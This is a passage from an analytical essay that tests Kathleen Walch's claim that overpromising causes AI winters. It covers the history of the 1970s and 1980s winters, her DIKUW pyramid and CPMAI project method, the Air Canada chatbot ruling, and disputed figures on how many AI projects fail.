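# Kathleen Walch on AI hype, overpromising and the risk of another AI winter

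## Kathleen Walch and the two past AI winters

Kathleen Walch is an AI analyst, trainer and podcast host. She argues that overpromising, meaning exaggerating what AI can do or how soon it can do it, caused two past "AI winters" and could cause another. An AI winter is a period in which investment, public interest and research in AI fall sharply after the technology falls short of expectations. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates the two winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Walch's warning relies on that history, so it is weaker if the winters had other causes or if one of them never happened.

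Walch came to AI from the events business. She and Ron Schmelzer worked together at Tech Breakfast, a series of morning events where companies, many of them startups, demonstrated what they were building. Around 2016 and 2017 more and more of the demos involved AI, she recalled in Pondering AI's *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch*. In 2017 they founded Cognilytica, at first a small analyst firm covering the AI market. It soon moved into training based on CPMAI, their six-phase method for running AI projects. The Project Management Institute (PMI) bought the firm in September 2024, and Walch told QRP International, in *PMI and AI* (2026), that she is now PMI's director of AI engagement and community. She also writes for Forbes. She and Schmelzer launched the podcast AI Today in September 2017. It continues under PMI, whose *AI Today Podcast* page names her as the only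 host. She has followed AI mainly from the perspective of organisations that buy and deploy it, and she gives a practitioner's brief account of its history.

Her argument also relies on a distinction between narrow AI, which does particular kinds of task, such as spotting fraud or recognising a face, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task that people can. In February 2025 she said that AI was still narrow. She thinks people end up disappointed when they expect it to do everything.

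### Where she makes the argument

Walch made the podcast episodes with Schmelzer. Their published descriptions are a few sentences long and often consist of questions, and asking whether a winter is approaching does not amount to predicting one. The dates come from AI Today's episode lists for 2017 and 2022 and from the episodes' own pages.

- 4 October 2017: AI Today's *The AI Winters*, the podcast's fifth episode. The description asks whether the field is still overpromising, and whether it still depends too much on single sources of funding.
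- 29 December 2021: "Overpromising and Underdelivering", in AI Today's *AI Failure Series* (2021). The question here is why people keep repeating the mistakes that led to two earlier winters.
- 31 December 2021: a guest appearance by both hosts on another podcast, AI with AI (2021), with AI winters among the topics.
- 19 May 2022: AI Today's *Is the next AI Winter approaching?*, on declines in investment, interest and research.
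- 9 December 2022: "AI Winters", in AI Today's *AI Glossary Series* (2022), a short episode that defines the term.
- February 2025: an interview with Galen Low for The Digital Project Manager's *Beyond Prompts*. Walch speaks for herself here, and adds the hope that no further winter will come.
- Undated, but from her years at Cognilytica: a column for Forbes on whether AI will fade again.

### The history as Walch tells it

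Walch gives her fullest account of the past AI winters in her Forbes column. The account below comes from the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of that column, *AI Winter Coming?*, so the wording is the Institute's and some of the emphasis may be too.

AI began around 1956 and drew money and interest until the early 1970s. It stalled in the mid-1970s, mainly because computers were too weak to deliver what researchers had hoped for. Interest returned in the 1980s as desktop computers became popular. Businesses could now use cheap machines instead of expensive mainframes to build expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules drawn from specialists. They came to expect a great deal, but storage was still expensive, which limited these "data-hungry" programs, and businesses lost interest. Today storage is cheap and computing power is abundant, so the remaining danger is that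 people promise too much.

That story includes two explanations, hardware and overpromising. In the 2025 interview, Walch gave only the second: "we over promise and under deliver on what the technology can do." Her interviewer, Low, added that the technology had perhaps not been ready.

### The 1970s

Computers in the early 1970s were weak. Richard Gabriel, a programmer who spent time at the MIT and Stanford AI labs in that decade, described the usual machine, the PDP-10, in a talk, *AI: Winter of Our Discontent* (2024). A large configuration had a 9-megahertz clock and about one megabyte of memory, which the whole lab shared. His home computer is now ten thousand times faster. He said researchers knew at the time that they could tackle only "toy" problems and needed much bigger machines.

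The researchers' methods held them back at least as much as their hardware did. Many of the problems they had chosen suffer from combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every element added. A program that checks every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices faces 2ⁿ cases. A computer ten thousand times faster could handle only about 13 more choices in the same time, since 2¹³ is roughly 8,000. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the British mathematician James Lighthill blamed AI researchers for failing to deal with this explosion.

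The promises were as extravagant as Walch suggests. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, said that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (December 2023), a column that is part of a history of AI in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

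It is harder to show that broken promises caused the funding cuts. One clear case is from 1966, when a scientific panel's report on machine translation was so negative that American funding for it dried up. The Lighthill report is a less clear case. According to Haigh, the research council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial lab at Edinburgh, and he finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on that lab set off an international collapse. In the United States the main funder was the defence research agency ARPA. In 1973 Congress barred it from paying for work without direct military relevance, and the agency became DARPA, with the D for Defense. Congress was worried, after Vietnam, about the military's power over university research, and AI hype had little to do with the change.

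Gabriel remembers it differently. He traces the effects of Lighthill through DARPA to his own career, recalling that when the winter hit, the director of the MIT lab suggested he follow a colleague to Illinois. His account is first-hand, but it comes from one of the few labs that depended on ARPA's money, where a cut would hurt most.

Haigh also denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. When the Lighthill report came out, SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what are usually described as the darkest years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in a large body of English text during the decade. A 1977 conference drew nearly 1,000 registrants, and in 1979 the field set up its own national association.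 Haigh accepts that the best-known labs may have suffered. He points out that their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so hardship at a few labs could shape how everyone remembered the period.

Other experts still count the 1970s as a winter. Ted Senator accepts both winters in *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a paper about lessons from the 1980s boom. The Oxford AI researcher Michael Wooldridge told Ellen Glover for *What Is AI Winter?* (2023) that the later winter was milder, which is nearly the opposite of Haigh's view.

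Part of this disagreement is over what "winter" means. A count of society members doesn't measure grants, and Haigh gives no funding totals for Britain or anywhere else. He calls his two data sources a first step, but they are decent evidence that interest in AI did not fall and that the community grew. The 1970s qualify as a winter if a funding squeeze at the leading labs is enough, but not if investment, interest and research must all drop sharply. Walch's own definitions are closer to the stricter version, so Haigh's objection applies directly to her account.

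### The 1980s

There is no such dispute about the late 1980s. In his next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh calls that period the real AI winter and blames a bubble of hype around expert systems.

To build an expert system, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists and wrote down candidate rules. They loaded the rules into an inference engine, the part of the program that does the reasoning, and ran test cases. When the system got a case wrong, they followed the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. A typical rule in Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, linked three observations about a bacterium to the conclusion, with a weight of 0.6, that it probably belonged to a particular group. The commercial showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn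 customers' orders into working configurations. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that expensive storage held back programs that needed a lot of data. A few hundred rules make a small file, even by the standards of the time. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. He had an interest in saying so, but XCON was a working product of about that size. Glover gives the same storage explanation as Walch, but Haigh and Senator do not include it among the causes they give.

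They mostly describe a problem of labour. In Senator's account, expert systems were brittle, and their answers became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. The systems lacked common sense, could not learn, and coped poorly with uncertain information. The major cost was getting knowledge out of people's heads and into rules, and because the world kept changing, that work never ended. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they needed to hire other scarce experts to maintain it, which few could afford.

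One project of the period, Cyc, did need a great deal of knowledge. Doug Lenat began it in the early 1980s to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading, and it has since grown to 30 million rules. Even in this case, Haigh attributes the disappointing results partly to the impossibility of keeping so much knowledge consistent, not to the price of disks.

Walch's other cause, high expectations, holds up much better. In 1984, during the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott told the annual meeting of American AI researchers that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, DARPA's big new programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, would collapse as its self-driving vehicles failed to roll, every startup would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, and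 said that some people called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money elsewhere, though Haigh notes that budget cuts under Reagan also played a part.

Gabriel has described his own part in the overpromising. He started a software company in 1984, and he and his co-founder worked out "the most outrageous predictions of market sizes that didn't revolt us as scientists" to win over investors.

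Still, big promises do not always end this way. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases. Both came to market at about the same time, through startups with university ties, and both were based on bold, disputed ideas. The database companies, Oracle above all, thrived because their product became something every large firm could use, while most companies never built the in-house skills that expert systems required. The size of the promises mattered less than whether customers could use what they had bought.

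### Did cheap computers help or hurt?

According to the Dukakis Institute's summary, cheap desktop computers started the 1980s wave. *The history of AI winters*, from the British accountants' body ICAEW, offers some support for this, linking the revival to the spread of computing through businesses, which brought new uses, more data and more investment. By contrast, IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes cheap computers supplanting expert systems and only later helping AI, by giving researchers enough power to run neural networks with many layers.

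The boom's best-known hardware was the Lisp machine, an expensive computer with special circuits for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Many developers worked on these machines, but the market for them collapsed around 1987. Senator writes that they could not keep up with general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers. By then, according to Gabriel, several companies sold good versions of Lisp for ordinary hardware.

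Cheaper computers probably widened the market for expert systems early in the decade, and they certainly ruined the firms that sold Lisp machines at the end of it. Expert systems themselves could and did move to the cheaper machines. Senator notes that the software tools for building them became available on personal computers. Hardware costs do not easily explain why expert systems declined, since the decline came after equipment got cheap. They declined because cheaper computers did not reduce the work of writing and maintaining the rules.

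### What survives if Haigh is right

This leaves Walch with one past winter instead of two. Two collapses were already weak evidence for a pattern, and the 1970s are now hard to reconcile with it. The founders of AI had overpromised about as badly as anyone ever has. Critics attacked them publicly and the machines did not do what the founders had promised, yet the AI community nearly tripled in five years. Overpromising alone therefore cannot be enough to cause a general winter.

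The late 1980s still support Walch's argument, and Haigh describes the role of hype in those years much as she does. Senator also says the most obvious lesson is that AI researchers should be careful about their claims. But her hardware explanation should go, and that changes how reassuring the present looks. If expensive storage had caused the last winter, cheap storage would be a good reason to expect no repeat. If customers left because the systems failed on unfamiliar cases and cost too much to keep running, the price of storage is irrelevant, and the better test is whether today's systems earn back what their owners spend on them.

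The 1970s do support a different worry, raised in a question in the podcast's 2017 episode, about dependence on single sources of funding. Early AI research was concentrated in a few labs that relied on a few sponsors, which Haigh calls hazardous. A single act of Congress, passed for reasons that had little to do with AI, put the most famous of those labs under strain.

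## How overpromising leads to a winter, in Walch's account

Walch's explanation of how hype turns into a winter is spread over podcast episodes and interviews. Pieced together, her account is that people exaggerate what AI can do, organisations buy it because of those claims, the results disappoint, and then investment, interest and research all fall. She and Schmelzer say much more about the early steps than about the last ones.

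| Step | Who states it |
|---|---|
| People exaggerate what AI can do | Both hosts, on AI Today, and Walch alone in The Digital Project Manager |
| Organisations believe the claims and buy | Both hosts, on AI Today |
| The results disappoint | Both hosts, in several places |
| A disappointed organisation gives up | Walch, but only about individual projects |
| Many give up at about the same time, and investors and researchers follow | Neither host, so the reader must supply it |

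### From the sales pitch to the failed project

In "Believing Vendor & Industry Hype", an episode in their series on why AI projects fail, the hosts warn AI Today listeners that AI does not solve every problem, and that a vendor's product may not solve the buyer's problem "regardless of what they may tell you". Trouble starts when companies believe the hype instead of asking the right questions. That puts some of the blame on buyers, which seems right, since a seller's exaggeration does little harm until somebody signs a contract because of it.

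In her 2025 interview with The Digital Project Manager, Walch suggested that companies skip the questions and go ahead without a plan because they see competitors using AI and fear missing out.

Some inflated expectations of AI don't come from vendors. A program that chats fluently about any subject can lead people to assume it is good at all of them. Low asked Walch whether it was dangerous or inspiring for people to think AI could do anything. "It's dangerous because it's over promising and under delivering," she replied. She meant something fairly mundane by "dangerous": people ask a chatbot to do everything, it fails at a maths problem, and they wonder why it can't do what a human can.

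Vague labels make this worse. Walch called "agentic AI" the hot topic of 2025 and said the industry had no commonly accepted definition of it. The term could mean autonomous, augmented or automated. In her usage, an autonomous system works without a human, an augmented one helps a person do a job, and an automated one repeats the same steps and needs a person when something unusual comes up. A company that expects an autonomous system and gets an automated one will feel cheated, even if the seller said nothing false. In the same answer, Walch said that PMI's own AI tool, Infinity, was going to have agentic capabilities.

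Walch gives two chatbots as examples of disappointment. On Pondering AI, she described Air Canada's plan for a website chatbot that could answer any question from anyone at any time. It gave wrong answers, and the airline lost in small claims court. New York City's chatbot gave out false information about tenancy law, and the city got bad press. Walch concluded that organisations must keep checking what their systems produce. She did not say that either organisation gave up on AI, though her theory of winters depends on some organisations doing so.

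### From failed projects to a winter

Walch told The Digital Project Manager that teams can spend weeks or months trying to get access to the data they need, then abandon the project before they have built anything. Low joked that this was "the Project Winter", and she agreed. But these teams give up because access to data is slow, which can happen even when nobody has overpromised.

A project winter leads to an AI winter only if several more assumptions hold. The disappointed company has to blame AI in general, because if it blames the vendor, it may hire another one and total spending stays the same. Enough companies also have to reach this point together, or new buyers will replace those who leave. Investors then have to take the customers' complaints as evidence that the technology doesn't work, when they could just as well see them as early problems that will pass. Research falls only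 if its funders lose confidence too. None of these steps follows automatically from exaggerated claims, but all are possible, and something close to this happened to expert systems in the late 1980s.

According to the AI Today description of the May 2022 episode, the hosts discussed "the 3 main reasons for a winter: decline in investment, interest, and research". If taken literally, this is circular, because those three declines are what a winter is. Walch separated the cause from the definition in 2025, when she defined a winter as a decline in investment and popularity and gave overpromising as a big reason for it. She did not include research in that definition.

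The 2022 list is more useful when read as a loop in which each decline could feed the others. Less money pays for fewer researchers, who produce fewer improvements, which gives the public and investors less to be interested in. That loop would explain why a winter can last for years after the original disappointment. The published description doesn't spell out this loop or give the order of the declines.

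In the same description, all technologies go through waves of obscurity, hype, plateau and decline. If that is true, AI would probably slump at some point even with fairly careful promoters. Overpromising might affect how deep the slump goes more than whether it happens.

### Who pays, and whether they can wait

In the fifth episode of the AI Today podcast, from 2017, Walch and Schmelzer asked whether the field still relied too heavily on individual funders, whose money could "dry up tomorrow" once people saw what AI could not do. Alternatively, they suggested, companies might now have enough money to get through another loss of interest. The episode description does not give the hosts' answers.

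The reasoning behind them is presumably that a field with many funders can lose one and carry on. When one agency pays for most of a field, one decision can stop the work, as American labs that depended on ARPA found in the 1970s. But this protection depends on the funders having separate reasons to leave. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10% chance of pulling out in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten leave is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all react to the same disappointment, the chance is close to one in ten, almost as high as with a single funder.

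A company that funds AI with profits from another business can keep going while customers are unimpressed, for as long as its managers want to, whereas a startup has to convince someone each time it needs money. But the two possibilities in the hosts' question are compatible. If a handful of rich companies pay for most of the work, the field can outlast a slump in public interest and still depend heavily on the decisions of those companies.

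This improves the theory by separating how disappointed people become from how much damage their disappointment does. The same broken promise could end a field with one nervous sponsor but barely slow a field with patient sponsors.

### The DIKUW pyramid

Besides blaming inflated claims for disappointing results, Walch and Schmelzer argue that the technology itself will fall short. Their argument uses the DIKUW pyramid, which runs from data through information, knowledge and understanding to wisdom. Walch went through it in the 2025 interview, and Schmelzer gave a fuller version on Pondering AI.

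- **Data** is the base: raw records, such as till receipts. Walch says you can't do much with data on its own.
- **Information** comes from connecting the records in reports and dashboards. The shop now has a table of sales by day.
- **Knowledge** is where both hosts put machine learning, which finds patterns in those connections and applies them to new data. A program might learn that umbrellas sell on wet days and use the forecast to order stock.
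- **Understanding** requires machine reasoning, which the hosts describe as the power to make connections between facts, observations and what machine learning has already picked up. It might mean working out that next month's roadworks will keep customers away, although the street has never closed before.
- **Wisdom** is at the top. Walch gives no test for when a machine would have reached it.

Many older versions of the diagram leave out the "U", for understanding, and go straight from knowledge to wisdom. Schmelzer thinks this hides the central problem, since machines can detect patterns without understanding them.

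In the AI Today episode *The Necessary (and often Missing) “U” in the DIKUW Pyramid*, the hosts connected the pyramid to the fate of the industry. They argued that machine learning would soon "hit the wall". They saw no sign that interest and investment were slowing, but thought a slowdown was inevitable at some point because "we still don't understand intelligence and how it works". Unlike the questions in the 2017 episode, this is a forecast. It is a very safe one, since it has no date and predicts only a slowdown, which is much milder than a winter.

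Their reason for it is weak. People have often built things that worked before anyone could explain why, and a machine that reasons might be another case. Ignorance about intelligence makes progress hard to predict, but it doesn't limit how far progress can go.

Walch also uses the pyramid to argue that AGI is a long way off. In February 2025 she called AI narrow because "we still don't have machine reasoning". If she is right, AGI had not arrived, but that is little evidence of how long the missing level will take to build. She acknowledged that some experts thought AGI was a year away, others ten years or a hundred, and that some thought it would never come. Soon afterwards she said that "you're just that one real breakthrough away", which is hard to reconcile with much confidence that AGI is distant.

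### Do machines reason now?

Schmelzer had discussed machine reasoning on Pondering AI in November 2024, with Walch taking part. He said that it was unsolved and explained why language models got sums wrong. They predict the next word, so asking one to do arithmetic is like looking up the answer in "a really big dictionary", where it probably won't be. But in the same answer he said that OpenAI's o1 model "adds reasoning" through its chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model works through before answering. Three months later Walch said that machine reasoning did not exist. She did not address o1, though she may have thought that what it did wasn't really reasoning.

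The dictionary comparison fits the AI of late 2026 badly. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading human researcher about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results Raju presented in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored nearly 90% on the finished set. When the physicists showed it their own solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its replies correctly identified errors in their solutions instead, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. Each correct answer took one human prompt and cost less than $3 of computing on average.

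A harder case came from OpenAI, which used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that OpenAI's first formal statement was "a bit too weak" to establish this. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

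Those two complaints give Walch some support. Humans had to decide whether the formal theorem matched what physicists mean by the theory, which was Douglas and colleagues' main job in early November, and earlier researchers had laid the foundations. But human mathematicians also rely on earlier work and on referees. The proof connects established facts to reach a conclusion that nobody had proved before, which closely matches the hosts' own description of machine reasoning. The statement "we still don't have machine reasoning" may have been true in February 2025, but it is now false, at least in mathematics and theoretical physics.

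Her view that AGI is far off is harder to test, because it concerns the future. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its predicted dates much closer in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than satisfy Walch's idea of AGI.

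Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

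This forecast is serious, but its basis is shaky. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The group's earlier scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75%. The shortest estimate that Walch mentioned in February 2025, a year, has also passed without AGI. Still, people who study the question closely put the odds at around even for the next year or so, so a missing level of the pyramid is not a strong enough argument for calling AGI "far off".

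### Reasoning without general intelligence

Walch's best reply is that reasoning well in some fields is not general intelligence. Proofs and physics calculations have definite answers that people can check, but much other work does not. Raju thinks AI has reached the ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do", which still leaves open-ended research. Kagan-Kans adds that physics depends on experiments, and that its deepest questions are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. Concluding that AI could run a laboratory or a company because it solved Raju's problems would be the mistake Walch warns about.

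The reply successfully defends her advice to buyers. It also supports her view that AI is not yet AGI, although "narrow" is now an awkward word for systems that do research-level work in several fields. But the pyramid still fails as an argument about the future. Walch thought AGI was distant because nobody had built the understanding level. If machines now have it in some fields, what matters is how fast it will spread to others, and the pyramid can't be used to predict that.

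This also weakens the theory of winters, because the predicted wall was supposed to make disappointment inevitable. Overpromising can still do damage without a wall, because expectations can rise faster than even very rapid progress. An investor who takes the AI Futures Project's dates as a promise and ignores the conditions could end 2027 disappointed with machines far better than today's.

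## Walch's method for setting realistic expectations

Walch's remedy for overpromising is to plan AI projects so that nobody expects more than the system can deliver. In a joint interview with Schmelzer for The Digital Project Manager, about two years before her solo appearance there, she said that if a company spends $5 million on a badly planned AI project with no useful application, its senior managers will probably never approve another. This is the closest she comes to explaining how one failure makes an organisation give up on AI.

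Her method is meant to prevent that, one project at a time. It helps buyers resist vendor hype but doesn't stop vendors from overpromising.

### The problem and the pattern

The first step is to ask what problem the organisation wants to solve. Walch admits that this sounds simple, but says many projects skip it because managers have read about AI and want to use it. If a task must produce exactly the same result every time, she recommends ordinary software, because AI gives probable answers and will sometimes be wrong.

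The next step is to decide which of the "seven patterns of AI" the project fits. Walch and Schmelzer drew up the patterns around 2019, after looking at hundreds of uses of AI, because people kept getting stuck on what counted as AI at all. The patterns sort projects by what the user wants done:

- Hyper-personalisation: treating each person as an individual, for example by fitting lessons to one student.
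- Conversation: letting people and machines communicate in ordinary language. Walch puts chatbots and large language models here.
- Recognition: making sense of images, sound and other unstructured material.
- Patterns and anomalies: finding trends and outliers in large amounts of data, as in fraud detection.
- Predictive analytics: using past and current data to help a person decide.
- Goal-driven systems: finding the best solution by trial and error, like the shortest way through a maze.
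- Autonomous systems: doing a job with no human involved, such as driving a car.

Walch told The Digital Project Manager in 2025 that the autonomous pattern is the hardest because its goal is to remove the human. One project can combine several patterns, and separating them can reveal an easier version. Schmelzer's example is a shelf-scanning robot that Walmart cancelled after spending years and millions of dollars on it. The robot had to recognise products and find its own way around the shop. He suggested that Walmart could have started with a camera on a cart that somebody pushed.

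The patterns were more informative when each needed its own software. In the joint interview, Schmelzer pointed out that a program that beats the best humans at poker can't recognise images. Today one model can hold a conversation, interpret a photograph and carry out a long task by itself, so a buyer learns less from the pattern about which technology will work. The buyer can still tell from the pattern whether anyone will be there to catch mistakes.

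### The go/no-go check

If AI seems suitable, the team does a go/no-go check, which is part of the first phase of CPMAI. The check has nine questions about business, data and implementation feasibility, and the team rates each one green, yellow or red. Walch and Schmelzer don't list the questions in their interviews, but an anonymous set of study notes, Knowt's *CPM AI Phase 1*, gives three for each kind of feasibility.

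Walch wants teams to estimate a project's return on investment before they start. The return doesn't have to be financial, but someone has to measure it. Otherwise a system can work as intended and still cost more than it is worth.

Nine green lights mean a good chance of success. Yellow and red lights mean a higher risk of failure, but Walch lets the team continue with caution, so the check is less strict than its name suggests. A company afraid of falling behind its competitors can rate its own lights, see several reds and go ahead anyway.

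### Six phases in two weeks

The full method has six phases:

1. Business understanding: the problem, the pattern and the go/no-go check.
2. Data understanding: what data the project needs, and whether the team can get it.
3. Data preparation: cleaning the data.
4. Model development: building the model, which is where Walch says most people start.
5. Model evaluation: testing whether it performs as expected.
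6. Model operationalisation: putting it to use.

Schmelzer told Pondering AI that they adapted CPMAI in 2018 from CRISP-DM, an older data-mining method. CRISP-DM has nearly the same six phases, so most of the procedure is established practice.

Walch's rule is to "think big, start small, and iterate often". A team should complete all six phases in about two weeks, then repeat them with something slightly more ambitious. Schmelzer described a team that has petabytes of data and wants to train a large neural network. It could begin with a few megabytes and a decision tree, a simple model that works through a series of questions and runs on a laptop. If nobody uses the predictions, the company has lost two weeks instead of a year.

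Tests also have to resemble real use. Schmelzer recalled that the AI researcher Andrew Ng and his colleagues had built a system to analyse radiology images. It worked well at Stanford's hospital but failed at an older hospital down the street, which had an older machine and slightly different procedures.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot, one of Walch's examples of failure, shows what the check can and cannot catch. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot to look for a flight after a grandmother's death. It said that customers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to give a partial refund.

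The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Rivers called the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information "a remarkable submission".

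Walch is right that Air Canada lost, but the ruling doesn't support her claim that the chatbot was a large language model. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Lawyers at McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that it may have used no AI at all, only prewritten replies triggered by keywords. This is more plausible because Moffatt's chat took place before the release of ChatGPT. If the chatbot did follow a script, the error in Walch's best-known case of AI failure came from an airline not updating its website.

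The ratings below are this report's own application of the nine questions to the facts in the ruling. They are not Walch's or PMI's, and Walch does not apply the go/no-go check to the chatbot in these interviews.

| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the problem clear? | Yellow | Explaining fare rules is a clear task, but Walch describes the aim as answering any question from anybody |
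| Will the company invest and change? | Yellow | It paid for a chatbot but did not take reasonable care over its accuracy |
| Is the return worthwhile? | Unknown | The ruling has no figures for costs or savings |
| Does the company have the data? | Green | Air Canada wrote the fare rules |
| Does it have enough data? | Green | The rule in question was on one web page |
| Is the data good? | Yellow | The web page was right, but the chatbot contradicted it |
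| Does the company have the technology and skills? | Red or green | Red for a 2022 language model answering refund questions alone, green for a script |
| Can it finish in time? | Unknown | The ruling does not cover the chatbot's development |
| Will the intended users use it? | Green | Moffatt used it and relied on it |

Air Canada could have gone through this check honestly and launched the chatbot anyway. The later phases would have been more useful, because a tester who compared the chatbot's answers with the fare rules would probably have found the contradiction, and regular checks after the launch might have found it too.

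The project may even have paid for itself. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each chat saved the airline C$5 in staff time. An award of C$812 would cancel the savings from about 162 chats. If one chat in every 1,000 led to such an award, the airline would still be about C$4,200 ahead per 1,000 chats, before the costs of the software, legal work and bad publicity. Walch's own emphasis on return matters here because one embarrassing error doesn't prove that a project failed.

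### Do 80% of AI projects fail?

Schmelzer said on Pondering AI in 2024 that 80% of AI projects fail, but gave no source. In the earlier joint interview, he put the figure at 70% to 80% and said "you can look online". Schmelzer and Walch repeated that range in *Why Most AI Projects Fail* (2024) on PMI's website, again without a source.

People often attribute the 80% figure to RAND, an American research organisation, but according to ITPro, RAND was citing other people's research. Its own researchers interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail, and those interviews can't establish how many fail. RAND published its report in 2024, after Schmelzer's interview, so the report can't have been his source.

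*Want your company’s A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022) had already reported similar numbers, citing unnamed recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. The article profiled a chief executive who sells AI software and promises customers results within 30 days.

Another possible origin is a February 2018 press release from the research firm Gartner, which predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Many writers turned this forecast about errors into a finding about failure. *Why do AI Projects Fail?* (2025), a post on the PMI-owned site ProjectManagement.com, corrects the mistake. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* also suggests that Gartner was misread, but adds that it is hard to be sure where the 85% figure began.

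The 80% figure is poorly founded, since it traces back to unnamed surveys and a misread forecast. It could still be true, because the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of computing infrastructure and operations, who reported that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return, while 20% failed outright. The failure rate is therefore 20% if only outright failures count, and 72% if anything short of full success does. In another survey, Gartner (2018) found that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations called their AI projects very or extremely successful. Both surveys rely on managers' opinions of projects at their own organisations.

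Walch (2025) later cited a still higher number in *Why your AI projects keep failing*, repeating an MIT report's claim that 95% of companies' AI initiatives had no measurable effect on profit and loss. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 projects. Fortune also pointed out that the group responsible, NANDA, was developing technology for AI agents and might benefit if current methods looked bad, though it found no sign that NANDA had skewed the results.

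Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who examined the report, objects that 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of those that had, a quarter reported success within six months, by a very demanding standard. Out of 100 companies, 20 tried and five succeeded. Only the other 15 can count as failures, which is 75% of those that tried. This is still within Schmelzer's range, but six months is a short time to judge a project.

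### Walch's commercial interest

PMI, Walch's employer, sells training and certification in CPMAI, so a high failure rate for AI projects is good for its business. The 2024 article for PMI opens with the "shocking truth" that 70–80% of AI projects fail and ends by inviting readers to get certified. In her 2025 column, Walch recommends fixing poorly managed projects by finding skilled project managers with training in AI. Much of her advice is sensible, and PMI's commercial interest doesn't make it wrong. But that interest gives her a reason to blame management for failures that better technology might fix or that no planning could prevent.

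In these articles and interviews, Walch, Schmelzer and PMI offer no evidence, their own or independent, that CPMAI lowers the failure rate of AI projects. PMI's *How to Avoid AI Project Failure* says that Fortune 1000 firms and government agencies use the method, which shows only that it is popular.

Success stories from customers would not be enough to show that CPMAI works either. Walch says many people come to CPMAI after failing with another approach. Some would do better on their second attempt with any method, because they had learned from the first. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without CPMAI, and define success before any of them started.

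### Realistic expectations go out of date

A realistic expectation of AI may not stay realistic for long, which is the main difficulty with Walch's remedy. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A company would have been right not to give such projects to AI then.

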